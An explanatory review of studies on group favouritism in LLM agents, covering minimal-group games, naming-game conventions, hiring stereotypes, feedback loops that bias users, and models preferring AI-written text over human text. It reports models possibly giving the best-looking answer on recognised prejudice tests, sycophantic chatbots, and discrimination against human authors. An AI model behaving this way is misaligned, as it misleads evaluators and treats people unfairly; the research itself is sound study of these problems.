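In Tajfel's experiment, the boys could not award money to themselves, and Wang and colleagues kept that rule. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested agents with and without it. In the free version, an agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In the costly version, it could also keep points for itself.

The study covered 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and three Claude models. Most societies had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to a member of its own group minus the points it gave to a member of the other group. The label effect is the increase in favouritism when an agent with no history sees the group labels. The history effect is the further increase after the agents have spent ten rounds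 dividing points among one another.

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
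| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When agents could not keep points for themselves, GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly all ten points to its own group because of a label alone. Across the 12 OpenAI models with a sizeable label effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when agents could keep points. Chen concludes that the effect in earlier studies was large mostly because agents gave up nothing by favoring their own group.

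However, part of that drop is arithmetic, because an agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide, so its favouritism can't exceed 6. In a follow-up test where agents kept about four points, the label effect was about 2.6. Chen describes the remaining points as divided almost evenly, but if the agents would have treated both recipients alike without labels, a gap of 2.6 means they gave roughly 4.3 points to the own-group member and 1.7 to the other. The own-group member would then have received about 72% of the points given away, compared with 80% in the free version, where the gap was 6.

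The version in which the agent gives up no points of its own is also the fairer comparison with Tajfel's experiment, since his schoolboys had nothing of their own to lose. The other version tests whether an agent will put its group ahead of itself, though the sacrifice exists only in the prompt because a language model has no use for points.

### What the agents had seen others do

Chen's main claim is that agents favour their group because they have watched its members favour one another. To test this, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with invented records. In the first, each group favoured itself. In the second, everyone split the points evenly. In the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, each group again favoured itself, but the recipient from the agent's group had always been stingy to the agent, and the recipient from the other group had always been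 generous.

The table shows favouritism in the costly version after each record. The labels were hidden, so the agent had to recognise the recipients by name.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
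| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All the models favoured the other group after watching their own group do so. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models also gave more to an outsider known to be generous than to an insider known to be stingy, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Chen argues from these results that the agents have no fixed preference for their own group and are conforming to what they have seen.

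GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example. It split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in live games, but strongly favoured its own group after reading a record in which each group had favoured itself. It had apparently stayed fair in the live games because it started fairly and then saw only fair behaviour.

Conformity better explains why favouritism continues than how it begins. In the first live round, before there was any behaviour to conform to, most models already favoured their own group when they saw a label, and they then conformed to the pattern they had started.

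"Conformity" may also be too social a word for this behaviour, because language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, and a log in which points keep going one way is a pattern. Chen tested whose behaviour mattered by showing some agents only their own past choices and others only everyone else's. Astra's favouritism was 0.2 after it saw its own choices and 5.0 after it saw the others'. Astra was therefore not just repeating its own earlier answers, but it could still have been extending the pattern in the other agents' choices.

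Claude Opus 5.5 copied its group's generosity to outsiders but showed little favouritism after watching its group favour itself. Chen suggests that the model has a built-in reluctance to favour its own side, which would explain the difference.

After agents moved to a new group, those from 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one. Agents rarely chose to move, however. When Chen offered them a free transfer between groups of unequal wealth, eight models never accepted and six others accepted at most 10% of the time. But after members of their own group had targeted them for five rounds, at least 92% of agents from 14 models gave up three of their ten points to leave. Staying or leaving according to how the group treated them was reasonable, but it isn't evidence that they valued the group for its own sake.

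Labels mattered most when agents dealt with strangers. When labels were visible, agents extended their favouritism to strangers. When labels were hidden, favouritism towards familiar agents fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models once Chen renamed those agents. A bias that seems to persist without labels can therefore come from remembering individuals.

### One sentence about personality

Language models are trained on text that describes the experiments psychologists run on them. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how much this matters by running four versions of each of several classic experiments. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and used either the textbook materials or invented ones.

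The results for conformity show why this is necessary. In Solomon Asch's experiment, people judge the length of lines after several others have given the same wrong answer, and about a third of them go along with the group. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never went along when the prompt didn't name the task. When the prompt said that this was an Asch experiment, the model went along 83.3% of the time, sometimes writing down the correct answer before overriding it. With invented strings of symbols in place of lines, it went along 39.2% of the time. A researcher who tested only the named textbook version could have reported strong human-like conformity.

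Bose ran the minimal group experiment on only one model, gpt-oss-120B, comparing the textbook Klee and Kandinsky groups with nonsense groups decided by a coin toss. When the prompt named the experiment and gave the model no personality, the model refused to take part in 23.8% of trials with the textbook groups and 10.0% with the nonsense groups. Adding a sentence that described the model as either agreeable or sceptical cut refusals with the textbook groups to about 2%.

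In the trials it completed, the model favoured its own group. When the experiment was named, that group's lead over the other was 22% to 25% of the points for the textbook groups and 13% to 15% for the nonsense ones. These figures are for the model with either no personality description or an agreeable one. Describing it as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable with disagreement reduced the lead to about 8%.

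The same sceptical description had very different effects on other biases. It eliminated conformity in the Asch experiment and reversed the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses. Bose therefore argues against giving a model a single bias score. The description also overlaps with what some of the experiments measure, since a model told that it is comfortable disagreeing with others may treat this as an instruction to disagree.

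The refusals make the favouritism figures hard to compare, because each figure leaves out a different share of the trials. If the model tended to refuse when it would otherwise have divided the points evenly, the completed trials would overstate its bias. Bose nearly missed the refusals because the program did not recognise their curly apostrophes and first recorded them as unreadable answers.

### How the bias compares with people's

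The table below shows each group's lead as a share of all the points available, so that these results can be compared with Tajfel's. For example, a 14–9 split is a lead of 5 out of 23, or 22%.

| Who divided the points | Lead for own group | Largest lead the game allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tajfel's schoolboys, Klee and Kandinsky groups | 13% to 22% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini, equal-penalty table (Wang and colleagues) | about 24% | 50% |
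| gpt-oss-120B, textbook groups, experiment named (Bose) | 22% to 25% | 100% |
| Twelve OpenAI models with a sizeable label effect, free version (Chen) | about 60% (median) | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, free version (Chen) | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120B came fairly close to the schoolboys, although the boys could not give everything to one side. Bose instead uses a 35% lead as the human figure, which would make gpt-oss-120B less biased than people. Whether that model is more or less biased than humans depends on which human study it is compared with.

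In Chen's results, the models do not seem to imitate people closely. GPT-5.6 Terra gave almost all the points to its own group, while Astra and the two newest Claude models divided them evenly. If the distillation argument were right, more capable models should come closer to the small advantage the schoolboys gave their own group, but these models did not.

Chen cites another paper by Lee, *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026), which reports that agents in arbitrary groups show human-like minimal-group bias in a single allocation. That experiment also used the free version of the task. The paper's title suggests a closer match with people than Chen found across a wider range of models.

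### Four explanations for a positive result

A model that gives more points to members of its own arbitrary group may have learned from human text that people favour their own side. It may instead recognise Tajfel's experiment and reproduce the famous result, or take the label as a hint about what the prompt's author wants. Favouritism could also be a sensible strategy under the rules of the game. Researchers can test each explanation by changing a different part of the experiment.

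| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern learned from human text | Train otherwise identical models on text with more or less group favouritism | The bias rises or falls with the favouritism in the text |
| Recall of the experiment | Use an unfamiliar task and invented groups, with no psychological terms | The bias shrinks or disappears |
| Obedience to the label as a cue | Say that the label is irrelevant, or include it among many useful details | The bias shrinks or disappears |
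| A sensible strategy | Rule out any return for favouring the group, or make outsiders the better partners | The bias disappears or reverses |

Recall of the textbook result is most plausible in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which gave agents in the role of schoolchildren tables with 13 columns, much as Tajfel did with real schoolchildren. It is less plausible in Lee's game of compliments and alliances. Chen points out that an agent reciting the textbook result would not favour the other group after watching its own group do so. This is a good argument about the effects of history, but it does not explain why many models favoured their own group before they had any history.

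That early bias could come from agents following a cue. In the free version, Chen's prompt told agents that they would receive nothing either way. More than half of the splits gave one recipient everything, but only a quarter did after this sentence was deleted. Replacing "group" with "team" pushed two models to maximum favouritism. A settled preference should not depend so much on small changes in wording. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied labels that named an agent's model family. It gave some agents the wrong labels and found that the effect came from the visible label.

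Lee tried to rule out that the agents were only following cues by telling them that group cohesion could bring an advantage and that competition between groups mattered. If they were only following cues, this stronger cue should have increased the bias, but in four of the six models the standardised effect was smaller than under the neutral prompt. However, three of those four now gave compliments in 98% to 99% of turns, which left little room for discrimination. The neutral prompt also displayed both group labels in every turn, which could itself have been a cue.

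Bose's coin toss is a better test in one respect, because it made clear that the groups were meaningless. Even so, gpt-oss-120B modestly favored its own group, but the prompt in that condition also named the experiment. An agent dividing computing time among jobs with different deadlines, sizes and owners would have much less reason to treat a group label as the point of the task.

Strategy cannot explain the label effect in Chen's free version, since agents with no history favoured their own group even though they would get nothing in return. Strategy explains more of the later behaviour, because an agent that gives to a generous outsider instead of a stingy insider may simply be rewarding whoever treated it well.

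Wang and colleagues left more room for strategy because they told each agent that its own final outcome depended on how others allocated points. If every agent favoured its own group, the average student would gain in the half-penalty table, where the option nearest to the agents' average gave the two students a joint total of 1 point, compared with −4 in the middle column. The average student would lose in the double-penalty table, where the nearest option had a joint total of −1, compared with 0 in the middle. The agents favoured their group in both tables. Their choices were also anonymous, so no agent could earn a favour in return. A strategic motive may have strengthened the bias in the half-penalty table, but it doesn't explain the rest of the bias.

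The remaining explanation, which both Lee and Wang and colleagues favour, is that models learn the general pattern from human text. One of Qwen3's answers supports this. It justified a neutral reply by saying that the two agents came from rival groups, although Lee's main prompt had not mentioned any rivalry. The model apparently added the rivalry from a familiar story about how groups relate to each other. But a model's stated reason need not be the cause of its choice, and none of these researchers tested the explanation by changing the text that a model learned from.

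They also used models already tuned to follow instructions. Lee excluded base models because they could not reliably produce answers in the required format. Tuning could have made the agents more responsive to labels, or it could have suppressed a stronger bias from base training. The even splits by Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are also hard to interpret. Their developers may have trained them to share fairly, or the models may have recognised a well-known test of prejudice and given the answer that looks best.

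## Whether bias grows when models interact and learn

A model that divides points evenly between groups in a single test may still contribute to a larger bias once people use it. A model's output can be more biased than its training data, a population of models can be more biased than any one of them, and a biased model can make its users more biased. Researchers have demonstrated all three effects, but mostly with biases other than in-group preference.

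### A slight bias in the data

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked sadder or happier on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

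The network probably amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels, altered so that 53% were "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random labels with the same 53% majority, it called every set "more sad". Random labels are unrelated to the faces, so the network is most accurate when it always gives the more common answer, which is right 53% of the time. If it gave that answer in a random 53% of cases and the other answer in the rest, it would be right only about 50% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²). Training for accuracy can therefore make a network always give an answer that is only slightly more common in its training data.

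Language models don't have to do this, because their base training rewards accurate probabilities. If 53% of writers use one word and 47% use another, a model can learn those proportions and reproduce them. But a setting called temperature, *T*, can widen the gap when the model generates text. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the 53% stays at 53%. At 0.5 it becomes 56%, and near 0 it approaches 100%. Generation settings like this may partly explain why Hu and colleagues' models were more negative about "them" than the human web text was.

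Models may also pick up a bias from descriptions of biased behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people had done, even when the reports clearly revealed nothing about what those people preferred. They warn that scientific papers about a bias can lead models to show it. Textbook accounts of Tajfel's experiments could lead models to show in-group preference in the same way, but the study covered only economic biases.

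### How a population settles on a word

Interaction can produce a bias that no single model has. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found that populations of agents playing a naming game settled on shared words by themselves, and that a population could consistently favour one word even when individual agents had no preference. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a two-word version of the same game to study how the bias depends on population size.

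1. The program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice.
2. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50.
3. Each agent sees both words and remembers its last five encounters.
4. The game ends when at least 98% of recent encounters are matches, or after 1,000 rounds.

Each agent tries to match only its current partner, and its prompt does not mention a wider population. Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with every agent in a population running on the same model. They used 11 word pairs, such as "man" and "woman", and chose most of them because models tend to show bias on them. With two words and at most five remembered encounters, an agent has only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded each model's word probabilities for every possible memory,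 then simulated populations of thousands of agents without running the model again.

A simplified version of the game shows how repeated matching can magnify a slight leaning. Suppose every agent in a very large population says "A" 52% of the time at first. In each later round, it says whatever most of the last three agents it met said. If a share *p* of the agents said "A" in one round, the share in the next is

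*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that all three said "A", and the second is the chance that exactly two did. Starting from 52%, the share rises to 53%, 54%, 57%, 60%, 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%, and after ten rounds it is almost 100%. The share rises because each agent follows a majority that grows every round, not because any agent has acquired a stronger preference for "A".

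In a small population, luck can give "B" the early lead. With the same 52% leaning, "A" has a majority in the first round 53% of the time among three agents, about 66% among 101, about 90% among 1,001 and almost always among 10,001. Adding agents makes the outcome more predictable, but not in proportion to their number, and has little effect once the outcome is nearly certain.

Flint and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African".

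| Number of agents | Chance that the population settles on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The simplified game cannot fully explain these figures, because a single GPT-4o agent with an empty memory had no preference between the two words. But an agent that starts out neutral can still favor one word in how it reacts to later rounds. For example, if it switched to "African" after a mismatch slightly more often than it switched to "White", "African" would become more common with each round. Testing one model on one question would not reveal this bias.

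### Magnified, created and overturned

In populations of 24 agents, interaction had three effects on Llama and GPT-4o. It magnified a slight individual preference for "Mexican" over "American", and it created a preference for "African" over "White" where individual agents had none. It also overturned an individual preference for "straight", so that populations more often settled on "gay". In Llama, this reversal appeared only in populations of six or more agents. The standard mathematical model of the game, in which each agent's preference stays fixed, predicts only the first effect.

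The results also depended on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly identical leanings between "her" and "his", but populations of QwQ and Phi settled on "her" while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". With Llama, the choice between "short" and "tall" was already certain in a population of two agents, but QwQ populations of up to about 10,000 could still settle on either "Black" or "White".

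To explain why large populations become predictable, Flint and colleagues worked out what happens as the number of agents approaches infinity and chance averages out. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, it changes at the rate

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*),

where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The sum counts agents acquiring memory *k*, and −*x*ₖ counts agents losing it. Once everyone remembers only one word, nothing changes further. For most combinations of model and words, however, agreement on the less favoured word is unstable, so a few dissenters can tip the population away from it, or else both agreements are stable but the population's starting point leads to the favoured one. Large Llama populations sometimes reached neither, and kept using both "old" and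 "young".

The experiment was somewhat artificial. Flint and colleagues asked each model to predict what "Player 1" would say, to avoid triggering its safety training. Strictly, then, the results show what happens when a model's predictions about a player determine that player's moves. The researchers also let any agent meet any other and never mixed models. When they let agents add short reasons for their choices, bias still appeared among neutral agents and grew with population size, but they did not establish whether reversals also occur in that version.

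Research on opinions also suggests that agents in larger groups are no less prone to follow the majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how an agent's likelihood of adopting an opinion varied with the number of others who held it. In groups of 20 to 500 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B or GPT-5 mini, the pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew slightly as group size increased, while the agents' own bias tended to shrink.

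Agents can share a convention without preferring their own group. When every agent says "African", there is no out-group, and the agents have not given African people anything or judged them more kindly. A convention could come to mark group membership if two populations settled on different words and then met. Agents would earn more points with partners from their own population, because their words would match more often, and they might come to prefer those partners, much as the blank-slate red agents came to prefer red ones. Flint and colleagues did not test this. Lee's simulations came closer, since trust in two of the six models clustered by group, but those agents had group labels from the start.

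Models can also have a larger combined effect without interacting, even if no single decision becomes more biased. Suppose five firms each reject half of all applicants, independently of one another. An applicant then has about a 3% chance of being rejected by all five. If all five use the same model and it judges the applicant the same way each time, the chance is 50%. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared hiring decisions by models from ten providers and found that their shared biases made exclusion across the labour market more unequal, with rates from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the demographic group.

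### New stereotypes from a few early hires

A single model can also develop a bias from the results of its own decisions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave models a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The model advises the mayor of a fictional city on 40 job openings. Each opening has one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each choice, the model is told whether the hire succeeded, and it earns a point for each success. It is not told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

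The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured how strongly a model sorted the groups into these types with a stratification index,

2 − the average over groups of *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

and *p* is the share of a group's hires that went to each job type. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four types, and 2 if each group works in only one.

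| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

People sorted the groups much more than chance would, and the models sorted them even more. Newer and larger models were generally worse. When both answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash among the models the researchers tested, so the problem extended beyond the models of 2025.

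The group names did not cause the stereotypes. When Wu and colleagues gave models only one opening at a time, with no earlier results, the index stayed below the level expected from random assignment. In the full game, which groups ended up in each type of job also varied from run to run, about as much as it did among people.

The likely cause is too little exploration. Suppose a model happens to hire a Tufa as its first doctor. The hire has a 90% chance of succeeding. If it does, the model hires another Tufa for the next job of that type and gets no evidence that the other groups would have done equally well. Each job type comes up ten times. A model that stays with one group until a hire fails will give that group all ten jobs if the first nine hires succeed, and the chance of that is 0.9⁹, or 39%. Any set of choices earns an average of 36 points, so the model's score doesn't show that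 its conclusion is false.

Wu and colleagues suggest that newer models stratify more because they draw more precise inferences from past outcomes. If so, the models are drawing those inferences from very little evidence, since we would expect one success from an applicant of any group.

In another version, the groups really did differ, with success rates of 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% in each type of job. Asked afterwards which group was best at a job, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Doubling the number of openings did not improve their accuracy. These results are weaker evidence of poor exploration than they seem, because even a model that spread its hires evenly would have hired each group only two or three times per job type in the shorter game, too few to detect differences of five percentage points.

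### Why a bonus for variety worked

Most of the obvious remedies did little. Asking models to reason before answering slightly reduced stratification in most of them, but the reduction was often not statistically significant. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made a significant difference in only one of four models. Telling models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, sometimes helped, but most of the stratification remained.

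Lowering every applicant's chance of success from 90% to 10% had a larger effect, presumably because frequent failures gave models a reason to try other groups. Llama 4 Maverick's index was still 1.23 when it answered directly, but 0.31 when it reasoned first. More information about applicants also lowered the index, especially when it was relevant. In a version about resettling refugees, adding age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42.

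The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety. If a model had already hired *n* people from a group for a type of job, hiring another earned a bonus of 1/(1 + *n*). After three Tufa doctors, a fourth would bring an average of 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 points, while the first Weki doctor would bring 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. The bonus made trying another group the better choice, while fairness instructions gave the model no reward for doing so. With the bonus, nearly all the models stratified less than random assignment would, although Gemini remained biased.

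This success is partly built in, because the bonus rewards the same even spread that the index measures. It shows that models follow a concrete incentive, but they might still rate the Tufa as better doctors. When groups really are suited to different jobs, the bonus rewards worse hires, as Wu and colleagues confirmed in a further simulation.

These stereotypes are not in-group preference, because the model doesn't belong to any of the four groups. The psychologists who designed the game deliberately excluded group loyalty. But the same process could produce favouritism if one of the groups were the model's own and the model happened to try it first.

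When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that people associate with those groups, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still stratified heavily, with indices from 1.21 to 1.52. The assignments were much more alike from run to run than they had been with the invented groups, which suggests that the models were mostly using associations they already had. Models can therefore develop new stereotypes about groups that have none in human data, as well as reuse existing ones.

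### What users learn from a biased model

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether people pick up the bias of a model they work with. A new group of 50 people judged sets of faces, first alone and then with the network that answered "more sad" too often. In each trial with the network, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. The researchers looked at the answers people gave before seeing the network's, so copying could not explain a change.

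Working alone, these people answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, they did so 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% of the time in the last block of trials. Another group worked with answers from people instead, and their bias did not grow. Those answers were less biased to begin with, at about 55% "more sad", but the label also affected how participants responded. The rate in the last block was only 55.3% when the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, and 54.6% when they presented people's answers as an AI's.

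The influence can also be beneficial. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate, while those who worked with a biased one became more biased and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop, and their experiment tested most of it. A network trained on the answers of slightly biased people became more biased than they were, and it then made other people more biased than the first group had been. They did not train a second network on the new answers to see whether the bias would keep growing or level off. They also did not measure how long the effect on people lasted.

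Their experiment closest to group attitudes used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. When asked for a financial manager, it produced a White man 85% of the time. A hundred participants saw six faces, each a different combination of race and sex, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the program's images and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead of the images showed no significant change.

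That is a stereotype about who does which job, and the experiment did not test whether people favoured their own group. A Black woman who chose the White man's face counted towards the effect as much as a White man who chose it. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment closer to real decisions, in which people took on the biases in simulated AI hiring advice. But following advice about an applicant is different from becoming more loyal to one's own group.

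Flattery could be another way for models to influence group attitudes. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that overly agreeable chatbots can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Participants also trusted these chatbots more. A chatbot that takes its user's side in a quarrel with a neighbour might do the same when the user complains about a rival party or another nation. The finding concerns conflicts between individuals, however, and conflicts between groups may work differently.

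None of these experiments measured whether using a biased model makes people favour their own group or become more hostile to others. Researchers could test this by sorting people into arbitrary groups and having them fill in Tajfel's payoff tables before and after several sessions with an assistant. Each person would get an assistant that favoured their own group, the other group or neither. If people whose assistant favoured their own group later divided the points more unequally in that group's favour when working alone, the assistant would have strengthened their in-group preference.

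## Whether AI systems treat AI as "us" and humans as "them"

In most of the allocation games every player was an agent, so the results do not show whether a model would side with AI systems or people. People write nearly all the text that base models learn from, and when their stories set people against machines, "we" usually means the people. A model that copied human loyalties literally might therefore side with humans. It might also favour the nation of the people who built it. A model could instead learn the general habit of siding with one's own kind. Developers train chatbots to describe themselves as AI, so that habit could lead a chatbot to count other AI systems as its in-group and humans as its out-group.

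### Human and machine sales pitches

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them identical applications under names that suggest different ethnic groups. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to test whether models discriminate against humans, varying whether a human or a model had written the text instead of varying a name. The study started with human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific paper abstracts, and 250 film plot summaries.

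Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then wrote competing versions. For each product, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the models wrote a new description from that list. For each paper, they read everything except the abstract and wrote a new abstract of about the same length. For each film, they received only the title and year.

A model then saw a human version and a machine version together and had to choose a product for a client, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. The prompt did not reveal who had written either text, and it was about the product, paper or film, not the writing. In the product test, both texts described the same product. An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), quotes the prompt for this test, which included an instruction to decide even if the options were more or less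 identical.

The machine-written text might have been better, so Laurito and colleagues gave 13 research assistants the same choices without telling them who had written which text. They reasoned that if the machine text gave good grounds for choosing a product, people should prefer it too, so they counted a preference for machine text as bias only where it was stronger in models than in people.

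| Texts | Machine author | People choosing the machine version | Models choosing the machine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap between models and people is very large for products, smaller for papers and inconsistent for films. Only six people judged each set of texts, and Laurito and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. People could also say they had no preference, while the models had to choose. The earlier version of the study included these no-preference answers in the total. Leaving them out raises the share of people's choices that favoured GPT-3.5's product descriptions from 29% to 34%, and GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to 65%. The gap for products would remain after such a correction,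 but the gap for papers is less certain.

Many models also tend to choose whichever text comes first. GPT-4, for example, chose the first film summary 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders so that this tendency would favor neither the human nor the machine text. But it can still make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of who wrote it, and picks the machine text in 90% of the remaining cases. Overall, it picks the machine text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, which looks like a slight preference.

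Both the models and people chose GPT-4's texts more often than GPT-3.5's in all three sets, though for films the human difference was only one point. A general preference for AI authors should help GPT-3.5's texts as much as GPT-4's, so part of the models' preference is probably a response to better writing. For products, however, switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the models' share by 23 points and the human share by only 7, so the models were also responding to something that people did not value as much.

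Laurito and colleagues suggest that some of the bias may be against particular groups of people. Human sellers sometimes write in ways that reveal their class, ethnicity or first language, while machine prose rarely does. A model that rated non-standard English lower would choose the machine-written version more often, even if it had no bias against humans in general.

### Résumés written by the judge

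A model that chooses machine text may favour AI authors in general or only text like its own, a tendency called self-preference. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) measured models' preference for their own text over human text and, separately, over other models' text. They collected 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI became common and had seven models produce new versions. The models then judged the results.

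After controlling for content quality, Xu and colleagues found that the major models' bias towards résumés they had written over human-written ones ranged from 67% to 82%. Their 2025 conference version gave a range of 68% to 92%. These figures seem to measure how far a model is from having no preference, so they are not comparable with Laurito and colleagues' figures, which are shares of choices. Controlling for quality also cannot remove every real difference, because clearer wording can improve a résumé without adding a fact.

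The comparisons between models varied much more. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own résumés by 69% over those of Llama 3.3-70B, but by only 28% over those of GPT-4o. GPT-4o had the strongest bias against human résumés, at over 80%, but no consistent preference between its own résumés and those of other models. DeepSeek-V3's results look like self-preference, while GPT-4o's are closer to what we would expect if it treated all AI systems as its group. However, a writing style shared by chatbots would also produce GPT-4o's pattern.

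Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates who wrote their résumés with the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. For example, if 20 of every 100 human-written résumés reached the shortlist, 25 to 32 of every 100 written by the employer's model would. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

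Two simple remedies reduced the bias against human-written résumés by 17% to 63%. One told the model to ignore where a résumé came from and consider only its substance. The other combined the model's vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own text. Xu and colleagues designed both to counter self-recognition, but the remedies' success does not prove that self-recognition caused the bias. The instruction should also weaken a preference for a familiar style, and adding models with different preferences would dilute almost any bias.

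### Familiarity, recognition and quality

A model might prefer machine prose because it is familiar. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and is calculated as *e* raised to the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, and at one tenth it is 10. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, and the writing of similarly trained models may too. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues that attributes models' preference for their own writing to this familiarity.

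Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models which were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Other researchers doubt that much of this measured self-preference is bias, because strong models often write better answers than their rivals and would be right to prefer their own. Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about answer quality.

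To separate these explanations, Chae and colleagues had models judge something with no prose style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200. Each ingredient was a single sentence giving, for example, a character or an event. The models' choices differed enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

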